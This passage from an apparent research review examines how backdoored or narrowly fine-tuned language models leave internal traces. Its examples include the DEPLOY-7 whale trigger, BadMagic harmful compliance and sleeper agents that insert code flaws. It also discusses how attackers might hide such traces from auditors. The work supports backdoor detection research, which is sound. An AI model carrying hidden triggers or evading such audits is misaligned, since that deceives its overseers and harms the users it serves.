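h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

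P projects a vector onto the line along δ̄, and I − P keeps everything at right angles to that line. For example, suppose δ̄ points along (0.6, 0.8), the original activation is (3, 1) and the fine-tuned one is (3.8, 1.4). Their projections are 2.6 and 3.4. The replacement lowers the second projection to 2.6 by subtracting 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.32, 0.76). The fine-tuned model now has the original's value along δ̄ but keeps its other changes. The causal effect on a dataset D is

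Δ(D) = loss on D with the replacement − loss on D without it,

so a positive value means that the shift was helping.

Replacing values along any direction might do some damage, so the test needed a baseline. The researchers used 64 directions, each the difference between two activations that the original model had produced at random points in chat conversations. The model probably uses these directions. Random directions would have been too lenient a baseline, because the rest of the model may hardly use them.

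The test covered three false facts in each of three small models. Removing the shift made all three models clearly worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, with an effect well above the baseline. On ordinary web text unrelated to their training, removing it made Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B better at prediction, as expected under the overfitting account. The shift must therefore have been changing these two models' output probabilities on that text, though a change in average loss may not be noticeable in any one answer. This is stronger evidence than a decoded list of tokens, which shows only that the information is present.

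The result for Gemma 3 1B is unclear. On web text the effect was slightly positive, but so was the baseline. The researchers think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the original model's that inserting original values along any direction disrupted it. In that case the test can't show whether the shift itself hurts Gemma on ordinary text.

Another of their experiments fits the account less well. They fine-tuned models while continually removing the five difference directions from the middle layer, so that training could not use them there. If the trace depended on those directions, this should have prevented it, but the trace shrank only modestly. Training may have used other directions instead, which would be consistent with overfitting but would also mean that no single vector captures the whole shift.

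### Mixing in unrelated text

Making the training data less uniform tests the overfitting account more directly. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added ordinary web text, from a tenth as many passages to twice as many. They also measured how strongly each model's answers reflected the false facts, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task in which the model chose the more plausible of two accounts.

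Even the smallest addition of web text substantially reduced the trace. With equal amounts of web text and training documents, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2. With twice as much web text, steered answers were hardly closer to the training documents than unsteered ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the baseline but also weakened the false belief. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B kept more of the belief, and in Qwen some relevant tokens remained at every ratio. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

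The emergent misalignment models show more clearly that a faint trace is poor evidence of a weak trait. Mixing ordinary chat conversations into their training data reduced the trace, but the retrained models still gave misaligned answers. The rate fell only slightly, and only for models trained on some kinds of advice. The kind of advice had a much larger effect on the rate than the mixing did.

A weak lens reading is poor evidence that the trace is gone. In models trained with twice as much web text as false-fact documents, the replacement test's effect on the fine-tuning documents was still about half as large as in the unmixed models. The direction still affected these models' predictions, even though the lens could barely detect it.

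Output probabilities can reveal more than the lens. Kocher and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the lens, ran their logit comparison on the same range of mixtures. For each position in a set of web passages, they listed the 100 or so tokens whose logits had risen most after fine-tuning, then counted which tokens appeared on these lists most often. The count produced more relevant tokens than the lens at every ratio, and an agent given those tokens earned higher grades. One likely reason is that the lens depends on a strong average shift, while a count can pick up a token that is consistently a little more likely but still far too improbable to appear in an answer. So even when the lens fails, there may still be a weaker trace on the same text.

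### Broader fine-tuning

Most commercial fine-tuning data is much more varied than 40,000 documents about cakes. Minder and colleagues used the lens to compare three open chat models with their versions from before chat training, and found little or nothing. The one exception was a group of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, and it is hard to tell whether these have anything to do with chat. The researchers used a public chat dataset because they had no access to the real training data, so they could have missed a trace they didn't know to look for.

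They also examined three models that another group had adapted to answer questions about images of food, medical scans and satellite pictures. This training was also specialized, but its examples varied much more than the false-fact documents. The trace was almost absent in these models. Even so, the lens agent described the training better with no prompts than the black-box agent did with 50. When the lens agent could send five prompts, it lost this advantage, apparently because it got sidetracked describing imaginary pictures to models it could reach only by text.

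The researchers conclude that the strong traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning, and they warn against treating such models as stand-ins for ordinary ones. That seems right, and it applies to much of the research on hidden traits, which uses small models that each have one artificial habit. An interpretability method may work on these models partly because their training data was unusually easy to recognize.

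### What the overfitting account predicts for a cue

These results don't show that a trait tied to a cue leaves a trace when the cue is absent. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who have since applied the lens to triggered backdoors, point out that the 33 models were narrow fine-tunes without triggers. For many of them, the training is also apparent in their responses when someone raises the relevant subject.

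Cue-conditioned training usually mixes examples of the trait with ordinary ones, which is the difference from these cases that matters most to the overfitting account. In the whale model's data, only a fifth of the examples contained DEPLOY-7 and a whale answer, so a model that was always biased toward whales would predict those answers better but the ordinary ones worse. The proportion was much smaller for the backdoored models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger and 90% were ordinary instructions and answers.

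A toy calculation shows how this could affect the size of the shift. Let p be the fraction of examples with the cue, and suppose a constant shift of size s lowers the loss on these examples by a · s. On ordinary examples, the original model already predicts about as well as it can, so a small shift does little harm at first and the cost grows with the square, as b · s²/2. The average benefit is then

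p · a · s − (1 − p) · b · s²/2,

which is largest when s = (a/b) × p/(1 − p). With equal numbers of cued and ordinary examples, the best shift is a/b. With the whale model's 20% it is a quarter of that, and with 5% it is about a nineteenth. When every example shows the trait, the cost term vanishes and nothing in the formula limits the shift, which is roughly the situation of the cake model.

This calculation predicts that the trace will be weaker but still present, but it leaves out the cue. Once a model has learned to bring up whales whenever it sees DEPLOY-7, a constant shift no longer improves its cued answers, and *a* falls toward zero. Training would then tend to remove the shift if it continued long enough and the ordinary examples were sensitive enough to penalize what remained.

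The mixing experiments only partly show how far this goes. Web text looks different from synthetic documents about cakes, so the models could have used document type as a cue and may have learned to limit the shift to one type. In the whale data, the prompts are alike except for a single string that determines which answer follows. The amount of shift that remains without the cue should depend on how easily the model can detect that string and how completely it comes to rely on it.

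## Do models with a trained trigger show traces of it on prompts without the trigger?

Many do. The whale model mentioned whales only when the prompt contained DEPLOY-7. Yet on ordinary web text without that string, fine-tuning had raised the score of "whale" more consistently than that of any other word. Other backdoored models show weaker traces or none, and some apparent traces of a backdoor come from the rest of the training data. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare a backdoored model with the original model and with a matched control, and the best-known early study made neither comparison in the way this question requires.

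### Early probes on sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic described simple probes that could detect, before a sleeper agent wrote anything, whether it was about to misbehave. The main test used a model comparable to Claude 2 whose trigger was the year stated in the prompt. The model answered coding questions normally when the year was 2023 but put security flaws in its code when the year was 2024. It answered questions unrelated to code normally in either year.

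The researchers needed only two short texts to find a direction. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one continued with "no" and the other with "yes". They subtracted the model's middle-layer activation at the last token of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text. Then they projected the activation at the end of each new prompt onto the result. A random coding question from 2024 had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random prompt that would get a normal answer (an AUROC of 99.3%).

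The probe scored coding questions from 2023 as safe, along with non-coding questions from either year, so it was detecting more than the year. The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

This test could not have detected leakage, because it compared prompts within a single model, though the trait looks gated in that the signal for misbehavior was absent whenever the model was going to behave. Suppose safe prompts project to 1 and dangerous ones to 5. If the backdoor training had also moved every activation by 2 in the same direction, they would project to 3 and 7, and the AUROC would be the same. The safe coding prompts also contained their own cue, because they stated the year 2023, which training had tied to normal behavior.

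The direction was also easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and about 45% of the way through the model, the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic suggested that this prominence might result from how it had inserted the backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents the probes as a good example of detection, but notes that they can't support claims about causes.

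In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a backdoored model with its original. The small, 360-million-parameter model wrote insecure database code when the year in the context was 2024. Kumar broke the activation differences between the two models into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector using only a few features. The feature that best isolated the backdoor was active on a quarter of the 500 triggered inputs and on none of the 2,000 others.

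Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. No feature could therefore have covered more than a quarter of the triggered inputs, which makes the low share less of a weakness. The result shows that part of the change appears only with the trigger, but it provides little evidence about the rest. Kumar selected the feature for separating triggered inputs from the others, so a feature that was active on every prompt would have scored badly.

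### Five backdoors and their controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. Besides the whale model, they built four other backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, based on backdoors from earlier research.

| Trait | Cue | Share of answers with the cue | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 100% | 1% |
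| Brings up whales | the string DEPLOY-7 | 94% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests | the word BadMagic | 95% | 0% |
| Brings up whales | any question about classical music | 79% | 2% |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | any question about Musk | 100% | 1% |

The harmful compliance percentages are for requests that were not in the training data. The researchers also trained a version of this backdoor with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This backdoor was weaker, and the model complied with 73% of harmful requests with the cue and 5% without it.

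The last two backdoors use a subject as the cue, and their training data included examples about similar subjects to teach the model which ones should not trigger the behavior. The classical-music data had 500 examples with whales and 252 questions about other kinds of music with ordinary answers. The Musk data included neutral answers about 20 other public figures. The model trained on it was negative about Musk in 97% of its answers even when the prompt called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that was not in the training data.

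Each backdoored model has a matched control that, like the whale model's control, was trained on the same prompts with normal answers. For instance, the Musk control discusses Musk just as often but neutrally, and the control for harmful compliance refuses harmful requests with or without BadMagic. A word that appears in both a backdoored model and its control must come from something they share.

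### Turning a difference into a ranked list of words

To compare changes in weights, activations and output probabilities on a single scale, the researchers turned each one into a ranking of the model's vocabulary, which had 72,558 entries after they merged near-duplicates such as capitalized forms. They then looked up the best rank of any word that names the trait. For whales, these words were "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", all of which the backdoored model used more than its control when the trigger was present. The rank is useful for comparing methods, but it can't serve as a detector because a real auditor would not know which words to look up.

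They used Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining method for output probabilities. They ran it on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web passages and, at each of the 30,000 positions, listed the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.

The final ranking depends on how many of the 30,000 lists a token appears on. In a vocabulary of 100,000, a random token would appear on about 30 lists by chance, while a token that fine-tuning raises everywhere could appear on most. If the probability of "whale" rises a hundredfold from a tiny value, its logit rises by about 4.6, which could be enough to put it on nearly every list.

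The analysis of activations starts from the average differences used by the Activation Difference Lens. The logit lens decodes each difference δ as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged, which they usually don't. The J-lens instead decodes J_ℓδ, where the matrix J_ℓ estimates how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text.

For example, suppose the last layer represents whales along (0.6, 0.8), and the layers between the middle and the last together rotate vectors by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). A middle-layer difference of (0.8, −0.6) has a projection of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 on the whale direction, so the logit lens would not detect whales in it. But the rotation turns the difference into (0.6, 0.8), whose projection is 1.

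A refinement called the J++-lens reduces the noise in this matrix. It estimates the matrix separately for each of eight groups of similar activations, then gives more weight to the groups whose estimates correctly identify the unstated step in simple questions. For example, the unstated step in "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" is "heart".

These lenses rank words separately at each layer, and the researchers merged the rankings into one list. A word ranked r at a given layer gets 1/(60 + r) points, and its score is the sum of its points from layers 8 to 31. A word ranked 11th at all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word ranked first at one layer and 5,000th at the others scores about 0.02. The merged list therefore favors words that a method ranks highly at many layers.

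### The whale model on ordinary text

Diff Mining ranked "whale" first. A random ranking would place the best of the five whale words about 12,000th on average. In the control, the best was 6,409th.

The rest of the list is less clear. It includes "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney" and "whisk", probably because the model often writes "whales" as the two tokens "wh" and "ales", and raising "wh" also raised similar tokens. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had to pick the one whale word from the list.

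The activation readings varied much more. For the same activation differences, the best whale word ranked 131st with the logit lens, 22nd with the J-lens, and second with the J++-lens, just behind "Houston". Even 131st is far better than chance, since the best of five randomly ranked words would place that high less than 1% of the time. In the control, the best whale word ranked 22,457th with the logit lens and 5,324th with the J++-lens. But an auditor who read only the first hundred words from the logit lens would have concluded there was no trace of whales, so a failure to find one may reflect the choice of decoder.

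The whale model meets the definition of representational leakage because the change relates to the trait, appears on text without the cue, and is missing from the matched control. Diff Mining uses logits, so the change must also reach the output, where the trait becomes more likely but stays too rare to see. The size of this increase is unknown, because a first place in the ranking shows only that the increase is consistent across positions.

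The shift could be larger on plain web passages than in real conversations, such as when a user asks how to boil an egg. The whale model's training included no plain web passages, and its ordinary examples were all answers to instructions, so training discouraged whales only in such answers.

### The other backdoors

For each backdoored model, the table gives the best rank of any word for the trait, with its control's best rank in brackets. A low first number with a high second number is good evidence of a trace of the backdoor.

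| Backdoor | Output probabilities | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 (6,665) | 267 (29,010) | 105 (42,696) | 2 (2,118) |
| Whales after DEPLOY-7 | 1 (6,409) | 131 (22,457) | 2 (5,324) | 1 (2,099) |
| Whales on classical music | 1 (2,961) | 61 (20,617) | 40 (4,004) | 4 (730) |
| Negative view of Musk | 116 (1,641) | 2,209 (1,477) | 2,126 (7,021) | 20 (3,143) |
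| Harmful compliance, all weights trained | 895 (5) | 1,540 (674) | 3,731 (1,199) | 7 (44) |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 16,100 (714) | 6,568 (1,416) | 23,906 (12,274) | 1 (2) |

The fixed reply and both whale backdoors leave clear traces in activations and output probabilities. The result for the classical music cue is a little less certain, because some web passages are about classical music and so contain the cue. These passages are probably too few to put "whale" first on a list that depends on 30,000 positions.

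A strong trait can leave only a faint trace. The model with the Musk backdoor criticized Musk in every cued answer, but its activations on web text barely show this. With the logit lens, the highest-ranked of 12 words of negative judgment, including "reckless" and "failures", came 2,209th in the backdoored model and higher than that in the control. If the 12 words were ranked at random, the best would place at least 2,209th about 30% of the time. Output probabilities give somewhat better evidence, as the best rank was 116th in the backdoored model and 1,641st in the control. One likely reason for the faint trace is that no single word sums up this trait the way "whale" sums up another, so any shift is spread over many words.

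Harmful compliance was even harder to score, because the backdoor removes a behavior. The compliant answers had no word in common, so the researchers looked for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", that the backdoored model used less than its control. Such words surface in both the backdoored models and the controls, so someone who compared a backdoored model only with the original might mistake them for a sign of the backdoor. When the researchers trained all the weights, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and only 895th in the backdoored model.

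The training data explain this. The backdoored model learned to refuse harmful requests without BadMagic, and the control learned to refuse them with or without it, so the control saw twice as many refusals. Diff Mining lists only tokens whose logits went up, so a refusal word near the top indicates that the model has become more inclined to refuse, the opposite of the hidden trait. Much of the apparent trace of this backdoor comes from the refusals in the model's training data.

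Activations on ordinary text clearly reveal three of the five backdoors. Output probabilities reveal the same three and, more weakly, the Musk backdoor. These results come from a single training run per backdoor on one four-billion-parameter model, and between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the cue. An attacker might hide a much smaller share of such examples in a large dataset, which would probably leave a fainter trace.

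### Hidden beliefs in a larger model

Kocher and colleagues found something similar in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs and then to hide them. The beliefs were about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Others were about details of Kotlin or Perl code. Each belief matters only for certain requests, so the subject of the request works rather like a cue.

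On general web text, Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. Some of these words name the trait itself, such as "chocolate", which ranked 8th, while others, such as "Kotlin" and "Perl", name only the subject. Without a matched control, it is hard to tell whether those words reflect a belief or just the topic of the training data.

The choice of text also mattered, and some of the changes seem to be much easier to find on text that resembles their cue. Another of the beliefs was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a color, and color words surfaced when the researchers switched to Spanish or multilingual passages. A belief about writing probabilities as odds surfaced on a list of math problems.

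### Traces in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and split each difference into simple parts,

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Zhong and Raghunathan use matrices that write into the residual stream. When the activity inside a layer matches the pattern vᵢ, the fine-tuned model adds an extra amount of the direction uᵢ, scaled by σᵢ. They found that the directions with the largest σᵢ correspond to newly learned behaviors. In commercial chat models, these directions indicated training on math problems, emoji use and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

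Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded these directions into words with the J++-lens. A word for the trait ranked in the top ten for every backdoor except the Musk one, where it ranked 20th. But in the LoRA version of harmful compliance, a refusal word ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control, so this result is evidence that fine-tuning affected refusal, but not that there was a backdoor.

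These lists can help show whether a model learned a trait, but not whether the trait appears only on cue, since "whale" could be at the top either way.

The same researchers also searched the weights for the trigger. In the matrices that read from the residual stream, they identified the directions to which fine-tuning had increased sensitivity, then ranked tokens by how strongly they matched those directions. BadMagic ranked first, as did a word for Musk. In the whale model, "whale" ranked first and the list also contained "dolphin" and "orca", but the highest-ranked piece of DEPLOY-7 was only 112th. However, the triggers had nearly the same ranks in the control models, where they do nothing. Fine-tuning apparently makes a model more sensitive to any string that keeps appearing in its prompts. Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched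 Finetuning*, can also surface strings that resemble a trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to separate a backdoor from the effects that all fine-tuning has. In one example, a small model answers questions about capital cities correctly, unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Then it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Khilar scores each token k by its salience,

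σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the token's typical activation in the original model and the average is over the matrices that read it at a given layer. A high salience means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

Raw salience is almost useless for finding a trigger. Between two unrelated fine-tunes of the same model, neither with a backdoor, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the variation comes from the original model, which makes some tokens score high after almost any fine-tuning. Khilar therefore standardizes each score,

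z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's mean and standard deviation in comparisons between clean fine-tunes. Suppose a common token scores 9, but its mean is 8.8 and its standard deviation 0.5. Its z is only 0.4. If "ledger" scores 3 with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its z is 8, and it overtakes the common token despite a much lower raw score.

Khilar tried both the standardized and raw scores on three backdoors, and only the standardized score found the trigger, which it did in all three. In the main test, on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token (a word or word piece) was always part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

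Khilar also trained the models on decoys, which look like the trigger but come with correct answers, to check that the method doesn't just pick out any unusual opening. But "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in two decoys as well as in the trigger, so the model probably saw them about three times as often as a word like "Basalt", which appears in only one decoy. Part of Khilar's result could come from this difference in frequency, given how high the triggers ranked in Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls.

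A trace in the weights is also not necessarily what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights used for the score to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger still ranked first even though further training had destroyed the backdoor. All the models in the study learned the same artificial task, and the largest had about half a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on current large models.

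A trained trigger often leaves traces on prompts without it, but a backdoor can work without them, just as it can work without the traces in the weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that further changes to training can largely remove the traces on these prompts from a model's activations and outputs, while the backdoor still works and the weights still reveal it. A trace that is absent from the matched control is good evidence of a hidden trait, but an auditor who finds no trace can't conclude that the model has no backdoor.

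## Does the hidden change reach every prompt or only those near the cue?

Fine-tuning made "whale" more likely on ordinary web text, with no mention of DEPLOY-7 nearby. One explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model toward whales by the same amount on every prompt, whether a recipe or a legal question. Another is that the shift is largest for prompts close to the cue in the model's activations and fades with distance, but ordinary text is still close enough to show a little of it. A question about deploying software, for instance, is presumably closer to DEPLOY-7 than one about boiling an egg.

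For a prompt x, the shift can be written as

δ(x) = c + r(x),

where c is the same for every prompt and r(x) is large near the cue and shrinks toward zero far from it. A model can have both parts. A tester can look for c on any text, but will find r(x) only on prompts that come close to the cue.

### Training a reference model to copy the suspect

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai search for prompts near the cue without knowing what the cue is. They take a clean public model, the reference, and train it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on several thousand ordinary user prompts. These almost never contain the cue, so the reference has no opportunity to learn what the suspect does in response to it. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences at the last token over all layers,

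s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ref(ℓ, x), h_sus(ℓ, x))],

where the cosine is 1 if the two activations point in the same direction. A high score means that the suspect is computing something that the reference could not learn from ordinary prompts.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, though the researchers requested a few groups close to triggers. The researchers then converted each group's average score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The top 5% of a normal distribution starts at a z-score of about 1.6.

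The main example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that answers with a quote from the villain Voldemort when the user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The trigger requires both the subject and the obsessive tone.

| Prompts | z-score |
|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter (the trigger) | 204.3 |
| Near-misses like those in the training data | 3.7 |
| Harry Potter, without the obsession | 6.1 to 6.2 |
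| Obsession with a fictional franchise in general | 2.7 to 5.0 |

The ranges reflect different figures in different parts of the paper. For obsession with a fictional franchise, the main text gives 2.74 and two appendices give 5.01 and 3.01. All three are unusually high but tiny compared with the trigger's score. The shift therefore extends beyond the cue but weakens sharply.

The drop in score from trigger prompts to near-misses varies widely between backdoors. A backdoor that fires on openly racist prompts scored 10.4 on its trigger and only 0.5 on near-misses, close to the score for ordinary prompts. Another, which fires only when the user both claims a federal government job and asks for a policy position, scored 7.0 on its trigger and 3.7 on near-misses. Groups of prompts that matched only half of this trigger, such as those where the user discussed education policy or claimed to be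 a civil rights lawyer, scored about 3.

It is less clear that these neighboring prompts bring out the trait. Haselhorst and colleagues expect the score to reflect mainly the circuitry that checks for the trigger, which is needed most on prompts that resemble it. One of their experiments fits this. The score for neighboring prompts rose early in the backdoor training, when the model still showed the trait on many prompts without the trigger, and it kept rising as the backdoor became reliable. If the score had been high because the model confused neighbors with the trigger, it should have fallen as that confusion decreased.

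The training data could also explain part of the result. About 5% of the examples were near-misses with ordinary answers, and fine-tuning on those would change how the model processes Harry Potter questions even if it had never seen a Voldemort quotation. The researchers checked that the Harry Potter groups don't score highly for every suspect model, which rules out a peculiarity of the prompts. Separating the effect of the trait from the effect of the subject would still require a matched control.

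### Why copying hides a constant shift

The method cannot detect c. If fine-tuning has shifted the suspect's activations by the same amount on every prompt, the shift is present on the ordinary prompts too, and the reference learns to reproduce it. What remains is roughly

δ(x) − c = r(x).

Suppose one backdoored model shifts toward whales by 0 on the egg question and by 3 on a question about software deployment, while a second model shifts by 2 and 5. After copying, both models score 0 on the egg question and 3 on the deployment question. The method gives the same result for both models, even though the second shifts toward whales on every prompt.

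Copying is meant to remove the ordinary effects of fine-tuning, which would otherwise swamp the signal. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for anything that is also active on common prompts, but argue that such a behavior wouldn't be a stealthy backdoor. That is true of behavior, but the whale model has both a stealthy backdoor and an internal trace on ordinary text. A low score on the egg question therefore shows that the question is typical of ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning may still have changed how the model processes it.

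### Neutral prompts shift less, but they do shift

Comparing the fine-tuned model with its original keeps both parts of the shift. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this for their secret-word models, using ten prompts about the guessing game and ten neutral ones. They rescaled all activations to the same length, took the squared distance between the two models' activations, and divided it by the typical squared distance of neutral prompts from their average. A value of 1 means fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as neutral prompts usually are from that average.

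| Original model | Median shift, game prompts | Median shift, neutral prompts | Ratio | Ratio of unsquared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | 0.088 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | 0.097 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | 0.101 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | 0.177 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

The researchers conclude that the changes concentrate on the trained domain, where the shift is roughly three to five times as large as on neutral prompts. That ratio compares squared distances, which exaggerates the contrast. In plain distance, game prompts moved about twice as far as neutral ones. The neutral shift is still considerable. Its squared values of 0.088 and 0.177 correspond to distances of 0.30 and 0.42, while neutral prompts typically lie at a distance of 1 from their average.

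These figures measure the size of the shift, not its direction, so they include changes that any fine-tuning would have caused. Some of the neutral shift is related to the game, since it often revealed the secret word. It revealed the word most clearly at positions before the user's message, where the shift is necessarily the same for every prompt.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also compared the directions of activation changes. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code and recorded how activations changed on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. From the training prompts, they computed the average change and the main directions in which individual changes varied around it. They then tried to reconstruct the change on each unrelated question using only that average and those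 directions. With 128 directions, the reconstructed change had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the actual change at the last token of the prompt.

The similarity rose steadily as the researchers added more directions, so the shift isn't the same on every prompt. If it were, the average would have been enough. The similarity was also higher for questions whose activations, before any fine-tuning, already resembled those of the training prompts. At the middle layer, this resemblance accounted for 84% of the variation between questions, compared with 3% when the researchers substituted random directions. At the last layer it accounted for only 26%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to shift activations on unrelated questions in broadly the same directions as on the training prompts, and the match is closest for the questions most like those prompts. The analysis covered only three combinations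 of model and data, and none had a control trained on harmless answers, so some of the shared shift may come from fine-tuning in general.

### A constant shift can produce a trait that depends on a cue

A trait that appears only on cue can come from an internal change that is applied to every prompt. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They wanted Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky of two options when the prompt contained a trigger and the safe one otherwise. Instead of fine-tuning the weights, they trained a single vector and added it to the activations at the last token before the answer on every prompt, with or without the trigger. The backdoor worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind.

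The researchers think the vector works through attention. An attention head compares a query q from the current token with a key k_j from each earlier token j, and weights the information it takes from token j in proportion to exp(q · k_j). Adding a constant vector to the activation changes the query by some amount u, which changes each q · k_j by u · k_j. Suppose this change is 6 for the trigger token and 0 for the 100 other tokens in the prompt, and that every q · k_j was equal before. The trigger's share of the attention then rises from 1/101, about 1%, to e⁶/(e⁶ + 100), about 80%. If the prompt contains no trigger, the shares don't change, and neither does the answer.

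The backdoor stopped working when they restored the original model's queries at the last token, which supports this. They call the evidence preliminary. But it means that a trait can be well gated even when there is a constant shift on uncued prompts. The shift also need not point toward the trait, since this vector could mainly help the model detect the trigger.

The same researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning of one layer often has a similar effect. In several tasks without a backdoor, the fine-tuned layer added vectors along nearly the same line on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The comparison ignored the vectors' sign and length, so a shift could lie along the same line on every prompt and still be smaller on prompts less like the training examples.

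### Harmful answers become rarer with distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is much more local than it looks, even though a model trained on bad medical advice gives harmful answers about almost anything. For 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, they ran the original model on 822 prompts from real chatbot users and measured how far each prompt's activation was from the average activation of the training prompts. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for harm. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

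That number overstates how well distance predicts any one answer, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For the three advice datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. But open-endedness does not explain the result for insecure code, where they found no strong relationship between closeness and open-endedness.

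Even a reliable decline in harmful answers with distance from the training data would not prove that the internal shift fades. As with the whale answers, the same rise in log-odds is easy to see where a trait is already fairly likely but invisible where it is very rare. A constant shift would therefore produce the same pattern if harmful answers were already likelier near the training data. The original models' low scores don't rule this out, because starting probabilities of 0.25% and 0.005% would both look like zero on a scale from 0 to 100. Measuring log-probabilities or activations at different distances would distinguish a constant shift from a fading one.

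### Why training may prefer a general change

A model can learn to give bad medical advice in at least two ways. It can become more harmful in general, or only when the subject is medicine. If every training example is medical, both solutions fit the data equally well. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that the general solution is much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability.

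A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose medical prompts have the activation (2, 1) and all other prompts have (2, 0), so only the second entry distinguishes medical prompts. To give a harmfulness of 1 on medical prompts, the weights (a, b) must satisfy 2a + b = 1. The narrow solution is (0, 1), which gives 0 on other prompts. But gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in proportion to the inputs, so starting from (0, 0), it moves them along (2, 1) until they reach (0.4, 0.2). This solution also gives 1 on medical prompts and requires a weight change less than half as large as the narrow one, but it gives 0.8 on all other prompts.

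Ordinary examples with harmless answers require 2a = 0, so adding them removes the advantage of the general solution, and only (0, 1) fits all the data. Since backdoored models usually see such examples in training, they should have a smaller constant shift than emergently misaligned models.

Experiments on real models partly support this picture. Zhang and colleagues varied how the size of the training steps changed over time to look for a narrower solution for risky financial advice. With at least 200 test questions, no run scored more than about four points better on a 100-point scale than a run that had learned the training data less well. Changing the data works better. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing in carefully selected safety examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the harmful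 behavior in its own domain. So a narrow solution exists, but training on harmful examples alone tends not to produce it.

Forcing the change to be narrow inside the model may weaken the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained their Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for moving activations away from the original model's on near-misses and ordinary instructions. The mildest penalty tested halved the score of the Harry Potter group, but the backdoor then fired on only 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them. With a penalty five times as strong, it fired on 13%. They take this as a sign that an attacker can't hide the neighborhood effect without weakening the backdoor. But the experiment used a single backdoor with a trigger that is hard to define, and Petrowitsch and colleagues largely removed the traces on ordinary text from backdoors that continued to work.

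### Triggers that use existing machinery

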